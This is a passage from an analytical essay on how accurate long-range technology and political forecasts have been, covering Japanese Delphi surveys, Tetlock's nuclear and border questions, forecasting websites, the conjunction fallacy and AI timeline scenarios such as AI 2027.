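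Yokoo reports that the share of fully realised topics grows as the surveys age, but the share that remains unrealised, about 30%, hardly shrinks. Some of these topics were much harder than experts thought. In 1977 the median forecast for a practical way to prevent cancer from spreading was 1993. In 1992 it was 2007 or 2011, depending on the respondents' field, and in the ninth survey experts expected a drug to do this by 2023. Because the same topic appears in several surveys, one mistaken belief counts as several failures.

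Other topics failed because a better technology replaced the one they named. Respondents in 1992 expected that by 2004 an international network based on ISDN, a digital telephone standard, would reach almost every country. Such replacements explain about 30% of the failed communications topics from the 1987 and 1992 surveys, though people may have got the service anyway. By contrast, topics about booking travel and ordering goods over a network did well, although none of them mentioned the internet.

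### The surprise of Dolly the sheep

Cloning an animal from an ordinary body cell first appeared in the 1971 survey, as a way to breed genetically identical laboratory animals, and the median forecast was 2000. For the 1997 survey, NISTEP asked about cloning livestock from body cells, and the median was 2015. In February 1997, shortly after the experts had answered, scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from a body cell. The 1971 forecast was therefore three years too late, while the 1997 forecast seems to have been 18 years too late, even though the second group had another quarter of a century of biology to draw on.

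The second comparison is a little unfair. In Yokoo's Japanese original (2010), the 1997 topic is that the technology will be "put to practical use", a phrase missing from the English translation. One cloned sheep does not meet that standard, so Dolly did not by itself prove the 2015 forecast wrong, though the breakthrough came earlier than the experts generally expected. Yokoo also gives the 1971 date little credit, taking it to mean only that about half the experts thought cloning possible in the long run.

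Yokoo uses the case to illustrate a weakness of the Delphi method. Suppose 20 of 100 experts had expected cloning by 2000 and the other 80 in 2015 or later. The median would have been 2015 or later, however good the minority's reasons were. The quarter-way date would also have been 2015 or later, because the minority contained fewer than 25 people. The second round might have shrunk the minority further by showing its members how far their forecasts were from everyone else's.

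Yokoo does not say how many respondents expected cloning sooner, so we don't know whether a correct minority existed in 1997. A median doesn't show minority views, whether they turned out to be right or wrong. To find out whether dissenters deserve more or less weight, a researcher would need individual answers on many topics, including those where nothing surprising happened.

The experts were sometimes too cautious. In the first five surveys, 20–30% of the topics that experts expected only after the 20-year grading had come true at least partially by then. The 1992 survey had 46 life-science topics with median forecast dates after 2010, and the committees judged that 29 of them (63%) had come true at least partially by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, which also had many distant topics, only one or two had come true early. Yokoo warned against relaxing just because experts say that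 something in the life sciences is a long way off.

A discount based on horizon alone would therefore have made some forecasts worse. It would have moved the life-science dates later, when many were already too late, but it would have improved the cancer forecasts, whose dates were too early.

### Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations

Unlike the Japanese experts, the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener indicated how confident they were. Their 1967 book *The Year 2000* listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright asked eight experts to rate each prediction on a five-point scale, and counted it as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay", the second-best mark. Only about 45% met that standard.

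Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, tried to work out how confident Kahn and Wiener had been in their forecasts. They wrote that, for each innovation, one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely to arrive before 2000, and that they would probably agree with about 90–95% of these estimates. This could mean that they expected 90–95% of the list to come true, or that they considered 90–95% of the items likely, each with perhaps a 65–90% chance of arriving.

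Muehlhauser preferred the first reading because Kahn and Wiener also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". That means odds between one to five and five to one, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If the items on the first list were more likely than these, their probabilities must have been above 83%, so a 45% success rate is at least 38 percentage points too low.

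On either reading, the authors were overconfident. However, they denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, although Muehlhauser thought many of their statements were most naturally read as predictions.

But this doesn't show that boldness caused the overconfidence. Albright graded only the 100 "very likely" items, not the 25 that the authors considered riskier. Grading those would allow a comparison. If 10 of them came true, for example, their 40% success rate would be only slightly below that of the first list, but the authors would have been much less overconfident about them because they had claimed less.

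The four best-rated predictions were cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and many uses for lasers. Two of the four worst-rated predictions were about human hibernation, one for hours or days and the other for months or years. The other two were the use of nuclear explosives for mining and similar purposes, and cheap missile defence. The successes mostly extended existing technologies. The hibernation predictions needed a breakthrough, but nuclear explosives already existed, so the need for a breakthrough can't explain every failure.

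### Does the field matter more than the ambition?

Albright also divided the predictions into nine fields. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field. That gap of at least 30 percentage points is far larger than the 5-point gap between difficult and easier predictions by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. The two studies used different predictions and graders, so the comparison is only suggestive.

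The Japanese results also differ by field, though in a different order, and which field looks most predictable depends on whether partial successes count. When they do, topics on the environment, safety, health and the life sciences had the highest success rates. Information and communications technology did well on full successes alone. Transport and energy did poorly overall.

Military forecasts have an even better record. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, assessed predictions that several authors made in the 1990s about weapons and equipment in 2020. Experts' ratings gave an average accuracy of 0.76. The difference in accuracy between forecasts about information technologies and those about technologies with mainly physical effects was large and statistically significant. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*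 (2025), Kott and Perconti restated the overall result as "76% or better", depending on how accuracy is defined.

An average accuracy of 0.76 could mean that every forecast was about three-quarters right, or that 76% were perfect and the rest failed completely, so it does not show that 76% of the forecasts came true. Both authors are insiders, since Kott is a former chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory and Perconti is its former director. They recommend such forecasts as a guide to research spending. Most importantly, armed forces help to decide which weapons will exist in 20 years, so some of these forecasts may have described plans already under way.

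Albright wondered whether the computing predictions did so well because of Moore's law, the steady doubling of components on a chip. If so, a forecast of enormous improvement in computers could be cautious, because the trend already implied it. A reader who judged the 1967 predictions by how strange a world they described would have doubted computing predictions that came true.

None of these studies separates the effect of a topic's field from the effect of its boldness. A fair test would compare bold and ordinary topics within the same field, preferably with the same expected date. The Japanese surveys have enough topics for this, but somebody would have to add the years in which topics were actually realized and rate each topic's boldness without knowing what happened.

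### The topics that experts leave out

Experts in a Delphi survey are graded only on topics the organisers chose. Under the ninth survey's guidelines, committees were to choose topics that could be achieved by 2040 and add later ones only where necessary. This removes many of the boldest claims before anyone forecasts a date for them, so a 70% success rate for the remaining topics is weak evidence of how the rejected ones would have done.

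The same filter can remove important developments. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, searched the Japanese surveys for topics that mention AI and found 13 in 1987, 14 in 1992, 10 in 1997, 5 in 2001, 1 in 2005, none in 2010, 6 in 2015, 29 in 2019 and 44 in 2025. The 2010 survey came out about two years before neural networks transformed image recognition. Some of its topics may have covered similar ground under other names, since one of its subfields was "intelligence support". But if the experts did overlook AI, the omission would not have lowered their success rate.

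Cuhls has a more basic objection to these success rates. Japan runs the surveys partly to influence what happens, so a forecast can help make itself true. In 1972, for example, ministries used the survey results to signal to companies that they should invest in the fax machine. A forecast can also make itself false, if officials dislike the technology it describes and stop funding it. Cuhls would count that as a success for the survey, even though a grader has to mark the forecast as a failure.

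Such influence could also distort a comparison between bold and ordinary topics. Yokoo found that topics respondents rated as less important were less likely to come true, and several that failed for lack of demand had low ratings to begin with. Experts may have judged well which technologies people would want, or the important topics may have attracted more money. If ambitious topics receive more support than ordinary ones, more of them will come true than the experts' foresight alone would explain.

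The recent surveys contain bolder claims about AI than the ones graded so far. One topic from 2019 describes a society where AI is so widespread that 30% of working-age people do not work. If NISTEP keeps grading topics after about 20 years, it will grade that one around 2039.

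## How fast does accuracy fall as forecasts look further ahead?

The technology forecasts graded so far are a poor test of how fast accuracy falls with time. Kurzweil's 20-year predictions did worse than his 10-year ones, but they may also have been bolder, and the Japanese committees graded near and distant topics at the same time. A better test would ask the same people for probabilities at several fixed time horizons. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began doing this in the 1980s, mostly with questions about politics and economics.

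### One to five years ahead

Tetlock's project ran for almost 20 years and led to the 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Participants typically had a doctorate and about 12 years' experience in their field. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a country's economic growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same, and participants divided ten points among them. They also answered questions outside their field, so Tetlock could compare specialists with well-educated outsiders.

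Tetlock wrote in a 2015 book that the experts' accuracy had declined toward chance five years out. Muehlhauser looked up the scores for the review for Open Philanthropy and found a smaller drop than this suggests. The table below converts those scores to percentages using Tetlock's rule of thumb. Short-term forecasts looked one or two years ahead, and long-term forecasts usually three to five.

| Forecasts | Average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies | Share of the variation in outcomes that forecasters predicted |
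|---|---|---|
| Specialists, short-term | 15 points | 16% |
| Specialists, long-term | 16 points | 13% |
| Outsiders, short-term | 15 points | 14% |
| Outsiders, long-term | 14 points | 13% |

The specialists' forecasts were a little less accurate at the longer range, while the outsiders' calibration improved slightly. But accuracy had little room to fall, because the experts barely beat a rule that gave each of the three outcomes the same probability. The small drop therefore doesn't mean their five-year forecasts were good.

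The project also produced little evidence about longer horizons, since only a few ten-year forecasts had come due by 2005. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) stress in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that the project never showed forecasting to be futile beyond three or five years. They write that accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead, at a rate that varied with the region, the period and the subject.

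### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

Tetlock had also asked a few questions about the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and by 2022 the last of those periods had ended. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, including India, Iran and Sweden, would declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a slightly different list. They also judged 40 possible border changes, through either secession or a dispute between states.

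Tetlock and colleagues chose nuclear weapons and borders to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Weapons programmes and border disputes develop slowly and give some warning, whereas nobody could name the US president 25 years ahead. The researchers also left out cases that were too easy, such as whether Iceland would acquire nuclear weapons. Over 25 years, 5 of the 42 nuclear questions (12%) resolved as yes: India once, and Pakistan and North Korea in both the 1988 and 1997 lists. So did 9 of the 40 border questions (23%).

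The table gives Brier scores, so lower is better. The last column shows the score a forecaster would get by giving every case the base rate for that horizon. This benchmark is hard to beat because it uses the actual frequency of these events, which nobody knew in 1988 or 1997.

| Subject and horizon | Base rate | Specialists | Non-specialists | Always giving the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear states, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
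| New nuclear states, 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| New nuclear states, 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Border changes, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Border changes, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Border changes, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Error grew by about 0.002 a year on the nuclear questions and 0.005 a year on borders. Nuclear specialists did better than non-specialists, with an average score of 0.034 against 0.057 (lower is better). In their 25-year forecasts, the specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance.

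Tetlock and colleagues suggest this is because the engineering needed for a nuclear bomb is much better understood than the politics behind border changes. In 1997 one forecaster wrote, "I worry about South Asia and North Korea", and all three new nuclear states emerged there.

The raw scores exaggerate how much skill the forecasters lost at longer ranges, because the imaginary rival's error grew too. On the nuclear questions, the specialists did no better than the rival at 5 years, but their error was half the rival's at 25 years. Skill did fade on the border questions, where the forecasters' error was a third lower than the rival's at 5 years and only about an eighth lower at 25.

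Horizon and expertise together explained only about 5% of the variation in scores, so other differences between the questions mattered far more than distance.

### Why events become more likely by a later deadline

More events happen in 25 years than in 5, so the base rates in the table rise with the horizon. If an event has the same chance *f* of happening each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it doesn't happen in *T* years is (1 − *f*)^*T*, so the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*.

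The table shows the formula's results for an event with a 1% chance each year. The last column is the average Brier score of someone who knows the 1% figure exactly, which is the best score anyone could expect without extra information.

| Years until the deadline | Chance that the event has happened | Best expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.09 |
| 25 | 22.2% | 0.17 |
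| 50 | 39.5% | 0.24 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.23 |
| 300 | 95.1% | 0.05 |

A longer deadline makes the claim more likely to come true, but it also makes a good score harder to get until the probability reaches 50%, after about 69 years. Even a forecaster who knew the exact risk would therefore score worse on average at 25 years than at 5.

A longer deadline also magnifies disagreement. Suppose one person puts the yearly chance of an event at 0.5% and another puts it at 2%. Their forecasts for next year differ by only 1.5 percentage points, but over 25 years the first should say 12% and the second 40%. Evidence from a single year does little to show which of them is right.

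The yearly chance can change over time. If we treat "more than 10%" as exactly 10%, Karnofsky's probabilities for AI that could automate most scientific work imply a yearly chance of about 0.7% until 2036, 2.4% from then until 2060, and 1% after that, given that such AI has not already arrived. A reader who thinks 50% by 2060 is too high would need to argue that at least one of the first two rates is too high.

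People often fail to compound probabilities correctly. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance of happening within five years should give it 36% within ten and 67% within 25, if the risk is constant. When Tetlock and colleagues compared forecasts with this calculation, they found that most people who started at 10% or more raised their forecasts too little for longer periods.

In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The table shows their average estimates, and what their ten-year estimates imply if the yearly risk is constant.

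| Deadline | Nuclear specialists said | Implied by their 10-year answer | Non-specialists said | Implied by their 10-year answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | – | 13% | – |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The specialists look far more consistent than the non-specialists, partly because of averaging. If one person gives a 0% chance over ten years and another gives 26%, their average is 13%, which compounds to 75% over 100 years. Compounding each answer separately gives 0% and 95%, which average 48%. The non-specialists disagreed with one another a great deal, so individually they may have been more consistent than the table suggests.

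Nobody used a nuclear weapon in combat between 1997 and 2022, so the specialists' lower probabilities scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than the non-specialists (0.85 versus 0.73). We can't tell from one outcome whether the specialists understood the risk better or the non-specialists were unlucky.

The same arithmetic affects studies that follow a question as its deadline approaches. In the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's later forecasting tournament, ordinary forecasters were no better than chance at picking the likelier answer about 375 days before a question closed, and almost always right just before it closed. One reader of Muehlhauser's review pointed out that some of this improvement may come from having less time left for things to change, rather than from seeing the near future more clearly. If the question is whether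 an earthquake will strike within a year, and none has struck after eleven months, only one month of risk remains. A forecaster who knows only the daily risk would therefore grow steadily more confident that the answer is no.

However, the tournament's best performers, known as superforecasters, were about as accurate 375 days ahead as 125 days ahead. Muehlhauser thought this was compatible with accuracy falling slowly over longer periods, but the tournament had no questions about events far enough ahead to check this.

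### Did forecasters expect too much change?

Discounting distant forecasts makes sense only if forecasters overstate the chance of distant events. They did on the nuclear questions, where their 25-year forecasts averaged about 18% but only 12% of the events happened. On the border questions, their 25-year forecasts averaged about 20%, but 23% of the events happened. Cutting every 25-year forecast by a quarter would have improved the average nuclear forecast and made the average border forecast worse.

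The bias also did not grow steadily as forecasts looked further ahead. The nuclear forecasts were about 2 points too high at 5 years, right on average at 10, and 6 points too high at 25. The border forecasts were about 3 points too low at 5 years, 1 point too low at 10, and 3 points too low at 25.

The boldest answers in the study gave a change more than a 50% chance, which meant at least 60% because forecasters could answer only in tenths. Across all three horizons, 51 of the nuclear specialists' 66 such forecasts came true (77%), compared with 46 of the non-specialists' 83 (55%). On borders, the figures were 56 of 74 for the specialists (76%) and 110 of 151 for the others (73%). The non-specialists' nuclear forecasts were therefore overconfident by at least 5 points. The other three sets of forecasts may have been overconfident too, but checking that would require knowing how often forecasters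 gave each probability.

These hit rates are higher than the futurists', but they count the same few events many times. If 30 people correctly predict that Pakistan will test a bomb, that counts as 30 hits. All the nuclear hits come from three countries.

Excluding answers of exactly 50%, forecasters also missed about two-thirds of the border changes that happened, giving them a probability below 50%. Someone who had discounted these forecasts further would have missed even more.

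Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were small and that the forecasters worked quickly, at about one country a minute. Forecasters also had to choose between 0% and 10% when they thought the chance was, say, 3%, and the researchers told them to round down if it felt closer to zero. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. The rounding has little effect on Brier scores, but a 0% forecast for something that happens gets an infinitely bad log score, so the researchers changed the zeros to 1% before calculating log scores.

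The choice of variables limits the conclusions even more, because the researchers kept only those that had changed in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. The study therefore can't show how well people foresee rapid change. The researchers also admit that the questions were easy and the period was calm.

By extending their error curves, the researchers estimated that border forecasts would stop beating a guess of 50% on every question just after 50 years, while the nuclear specialists' forecasts would still beat it after 100. This benchmark is too easy for rare events. Guessing 50% every time scores 0.25, while predicting that no border would change in 25 years would have earned a better score, 0.23.

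### What do forecasting websites show?

Websites where hobbyists record their predictions have far more data, but most of it covers short horizons. In 2021 Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, analysed 47,548 predictions from PredictionBook, where anyone can post a question or judge the result.

Dillon also worked out how to correct the users' forecasts at each horizon. He took users with at least 25 predictions and used half of the data to fit a straight line relating the probabilities they gave to how often the events happened. The last column shows the corrected value of a 60% forecast.

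| Horizon | Predictions | Brier score | A 60% forecast after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 55% |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 44% |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 45% |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 41% |

The Brier scores improve as forecasts look further ahead, the opposite of what Tetlock and colleagues found. Dillon thought the long-range questions were easier. If people post safer questions about the distant future, long-range forecasts can score better overall even if accuracy on every question falls with distance. PredictionBook users gave fewer high probabilities at long range, and a confident "no" about something unlikely scores well at any range.

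The last column, by contrast, shows that events happened less often than users said they would. The gap was much larger beyond one year but then stayed roughly the same, so a forecast for six years ahead needed only slightly more correction than one for two years ahead. Dillon suspected that users neglected base rates. Most of the questions were about whether some particular thing would happen, and people may hesitate to give a low probability to a plausible story.

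This is the most direct estimate so far of a discount for horizon, but it is rough. Only 194 of the predictions Dillon used to check calibration beyond five years were above 50%. When he tried the corrected forecasts on the other half of the data, they were still not well calibrated. The line also turns a 10% forecast for more than five years ahead into a negative probability, and Dillon didn't recommend using it to adjust long-term forecasts. It corrects every "yes" answer, whether or not the claim is bold, so it can't show whether bold claims need a larger discount than ordinary claims with the same deadline.

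Metaculus has stricter rules for judging questions, and Dillon could see only its "community prediction", a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Across 798 questions, this median scored 0.151 within a year of the answer and about 0.17 further out. It was very well calibrated within a year, but at longer horizons events again happened less often than the community expected.

A newer analysis, *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions* (2023), looked at 1,374 resolved questions and found almost no correlation (0.01) between how long a question ran and how accurate its predictions were. It has the same problem as the PredictionBook scores because it compares different questions, and a question that runs for five years may be about something more predictable than one that runs for a month.

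Comparing scores at a fixed time before the answer would be better. In 2023 the community's average Brier score was 0.112 one month before the answer, 0.145 a year before and 0.133 three years before. The one-month score covers 1,463 questions, but the three-year score covers only 57. At five years the score was 0.278, worse than saying 50% every time, but only eight questions had run long enough to count.

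## Does adding detail make a forecast less reliable?

Adding a detail to a forecast, unlike extending its deadline, can only lower its chance of coming true or leave it unchanged. This is called the conjunction rule. For example, a forecast that growth will reach 3% in 2035 with unemployment below 4% comes true only if both parts do, so it can't be more probable than either part alone. How much the probability falls depends on how the details are related. The rule doesn't show whether forecasters lower their probabilities by enough.

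### What each extra condition costs

If a forecast has five independent conditions, each with an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

But the conditions of a forecast often share a cause. Suppose all five concern one industry, which has an 80% chance of staying well funded. If it does, each condition has a 95% chance of holding, and if it doesn't, each has a 20% chance. Each condition still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all five hold is now 62%.

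| Condition | Chance if the earlier ones held (shared cause) | All so far hold (independent) | All so far hold (shared cause) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 91% | 64% | 73% |
| 3 | 94% | 51% | 69% |
| 4 | 95% | 41% | 65% |
| 5 | 95% | 33% | 62% |

The second column rises because each success is evidence that the industry is well funded. If all we know is that each of the five conditions has an 80% chance, the chance that all five hold could be anywhere from 0%, if exactly one fails in every case, to 80%, if they always hold or fail together.

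State polling errors in the 2016 US presidential election had a shared cause. Quanta Magazine (2016) described a systemic polling error that understated Donald Trump's support in key states by two to six percentage points. A forecast that treated each state's error as independent would have made a string of upsets look far less likely than it was.

### When multiplying exaggerates the discount

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. HotAir's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) quotes the calculation, which gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each of the contest's six stages. Six 50% chances multiply to 1.6%.

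When Trump had passed four of the stages, prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of the nomination, while Silver's figures for the remaining two implied 25%. Yudkowsky used the case in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* to explain how such calculations go wrong. The probability for each stage should assume that the candidate passed all the earlier ones, and a Trump who had won for months was a much stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind in August. Yudkowsky thinks people rarely adjust their estimates enough when they only imagine such a surprise.

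Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, gave two other reasons to distrust forecasts that split an outcome into stages. There may be several ways to reach the outcome, so some of the listed stages may not be necessary. People also tend to give each stage a middling probability, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing more stages.

The markets' 74% also reflected months of other news, so it doesn't prove that Silver's August estimate was careless. But Silver agreed in his 2016 review, *How I Acted Like a Pundit and Screwed Up on Donald Trump*, that 2% had been too low, and he thought 10% or 15% would have been appropriate.

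Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected to calling the method a fallacy. One who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project recalled that its top forecasters routinely broke questions into stages. The objection is fair, because multiplying the probabilities is correct if each is conditional on the earlier stages and every stage is necessary. But small errors in the same direction build up.

A forecast's probability can fall quickly as required steps are added. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) listed ten steps they thought necessary before AI could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Their probabilities ranged from 16%, for running costs falling below $25 an hour, to 95%, for avoiding a severe depression. Multiplied together, the ten probabilities came to 0.4%.

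Their steps averaged about 58% (geometric mean). An average of 79% would have given an answer of 10%, the low end of the range held by the judges of the contest they had entered. A 21-point difference in the average step therefore changes the result 25-fold.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives low odds, but argued that they had conditioned properly. For example, they assumed that a world close to such AI would build chip factories much faster than today's. They also thought it would face a higher risk of war and heavy regulation, so conditioning lowered some of their figures. Correlation between steps can therefore raise or lower the final estimate, and a reader has to check the steps one at a time.

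### Why a detailed story can feel more likely

People often break the conjunction rule when a detail fits the story. In the best-known experiment from Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination. They were then asked which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

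Perhaps the students took "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman had another 119 people rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, and 82% still rated the feminist bank teller as more probable. Training helped, but 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the same mistake.

Experts made this error in their own subject too. Doctors ranked how likely a patient with a blood clot in the lung was to have various symptoms. Across five such problems, an average of 91% ranked the combination of a typical and an unusual symptom as more likely than the unusual symptom alone. Almost all the doctors who were asked said they had not assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one.

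Tversky and Kahneman also tested forecasts. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. Students answered similar questions about the chance of a flood in North America drowning more than 1,000 people, and each student also saw only one version.

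| Outcome | Average estimate, outcome alone | Average estimate, with a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations (forecasters) | 0.14% | 0.47%, after an invasion of Poland |
| US oil consumption falls 30% (forecasters) | 0.22% | 0.36%, with a dramatic rise in oil prices |
| Flood drowns more than 1,000 people (students) | 2.2% | 3.1%, after a Californian earthquake |

Adding an invasion to the forecast more than tripled the forecasters' probability estimate, though an added detail can only lower a probability or leave it unchanged. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that when a cause seems to explain an outcome well, people give a higher estimate of both happening. They thought adding a price rise to the oil forecast had a smaller effect because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices.

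These results suggest that people tend to be overconfident in detailed forecasts, because details that make a forecast less likely to come true can make people more confident in it. But we can't infer the size of the discount from these results, since Tversky and Kahneman designed the problems to produce errors. We also can't tell from the experiment which group was wrong. The second group may have overrated the invasion story, or the first may have underrated a break in relations because nobody had thought of a way it could happen. A detailed scenario may therefore lead people to overrate its own chances while helping them judge the general claim more accurately.

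People make this error less often when they estimate numbers of people instead of percentages, and when they also estimate each part separately. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher figure for the second. This fell to 25% when the question asked for numbers out of 100 men, and to 11% when it also asked how many were over 55. A forecaster can similarly estimate the plain outcome, and each part of the story, before estimating the whole.

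### Is a scenario a forecast of every detail?

People who write long scenarios often say they are describing one possible path, which is a reasonable defence. Suppose a scenario contains 20 independent details, each with an 80% chance of coming true. The whole story has only a 1.2% chance of coming true, but every other exact combination of outcomes is less likely. A grader who treats the story as one claim will almost certainly mark it false, even though about 16 of the 20 details will probably be right.

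*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027, raises this problem. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, explained in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* that a scenario has to pick one path, and that giving a probability for each event would be awkward. It also conceded that writing a detailed story can make the writers overestimate its likelihood, and that readers can't tell which details matter. GO-Science, the British government's science office, avoids the issue in *AI Scenarios 2030* by offering five scenarios for testing policies, and it expects the real future to mix elements of each.

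AI Futures Project prefers to grade its own *AI 2027* scenario on direction and pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), it checks whether events are roughly following the scenario, estimates how fast, and adjusts later forecasts to match. On its quantitative measures, events moved at about 65% of the predicted speed.

This method keeps information that a verdict of "false" would discard, but it is lenient. A scenario that runs late has its dates wrong, and readers may have relied on those dates. Almost any outcome can also be called "roughly on track" unless the authors say in advance which measures count and what would show that the direction was wrong.

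Leaving out surprises can also bias the predicted pace of progress. In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, called the scenario unrealistically smooth. It argued that a hardware breakthrough could speed progress up, but not by as much as firm regulation or a war could slow it down. Tversky and Kahneman had observed more generally that people find it easier to picture a plan succeeding through a series of likely steps than failing in one of many unlikely ways.

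A scenario's low probability is weak evidence against the broader claim it illustrates. The claim that AI will transform the economy by 2050 could come true in many ways, so it may be quite likely even if every written scenario has less than a 1% chance of happening.

### Precise probabilities are a different kind of detail

Giving a claim a 63% chance instead of calling it "likely" doesn't add anything else that has to come true, so the conjunction rule gives no reason to distrust precise probabilities. They also prevent misunderstandings. Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that in 1961 US military chiefs privately gave the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of succeeding. The chiefs wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean the odds were good.

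Friedman and colleagues tested whether precise probabilities make forecasts more accurate than vague ones. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made for the Good Judgment Project on 380 questions about world politics. They rounded each forecast to the middle of a band, as if the forecaster had used a vaguer phrase, and recalculated the Brier scores. With only two bands, every forecast above 50% became 75%.

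| Forecasts rounded to | Average worsening, all forecasters | Average worsening, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven phrases used by US intelligence | 0.7% | 6% |
| Three levels of confidence | 12% | 236% |
| Two bands | 31% | 562% |

The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their scores were already close to zero, so a small loss is a large percentage. On the typical question, using two bands made their scores 142% worse.

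Results were more mixed for very low probabilities, where many bold claims belong. When Friedman and colleagues rounded all forecasts from 0% to 14% to the middle of that range, superforecasters did much worse on both the Brier and log scores. But across all forecasters, the log score on the typical question improved by 7.5%, because log scoring heavily penalizes near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong. So the best forecasters could distinguish a 1% chance from a 10% chance, but most others were probably too sure that unlikely things wouldn't happen.

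The forecasts looked only 76 days ahead on average, so the study can't show whether precision helps over decades.

### Which old forecasts can anyone grade?

Many long-range forecasts are too vague to grade, like the 1964 one about "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", so collections of graded forecasts leave them out. Muehlhauser gives other examples from 1964. One was for "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate they had to be. Another was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet could have fulfilled that forecast in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions.

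Even exact forecasts can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans who would be 14 or older in 2000, but the researchers Muehlhauser commissioned found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people 15 or older. Forecasters also had little reason to be careful because, as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known long-range studies had ever gone back to check them.

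The forecasts that get graded are therefore more specific than forecasts in general. This probably makes bold forecasts look more accurate than they were, because some that failed were too vague to grade. The forecast of "high-IQ machines" failed if it is read as a bold claim, but it is left out because it can also be read loosely enough for a chess computer to count, which makes it much less bold. Forecasts that continue a trend in population or fuel efficiency usually include a number, so fewer of them are left out.

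There is also a bias in the other direction, because a forecast of a large change can be graded only if it gives a date and a measurable threshold, and each of those adds a way to be wrong. Some failures that graders blame on a prediction's size may come from its details. Arb's difficulty ratings can't separate the two because they combine size and detail.

The missing vague claims probably matter more, because they could never have counted as failures, but nobody has measured either effect. A researcher could measure both by having several people who don't know what happened rewrite each vague forecast as a precise one, then grading the precise versions.

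## Do forecasters who depart from the consensus do worse?

Distance from the consensus is easiest to study when many people forecast the same number at the same time, as economists do with inflation and stock analysts do with company profits. Both groups find out within months how accurate their forecasts were. Researchers have used such forecasts to test whether people who depart from the consensus do worse, and two well-known studies seem to have opposite results.

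### Economists who foresaw the surprises

Denrell and Fang (2010) answer yes in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*. They used three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation from the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists, and called an outcome extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the economists' average prediction. For each economist, they calculated how often his or her own forecast was also more than 20% from the average when the outcome was extreme. Economists with higher rates had larger errors overall, with a correlation of 0.53.

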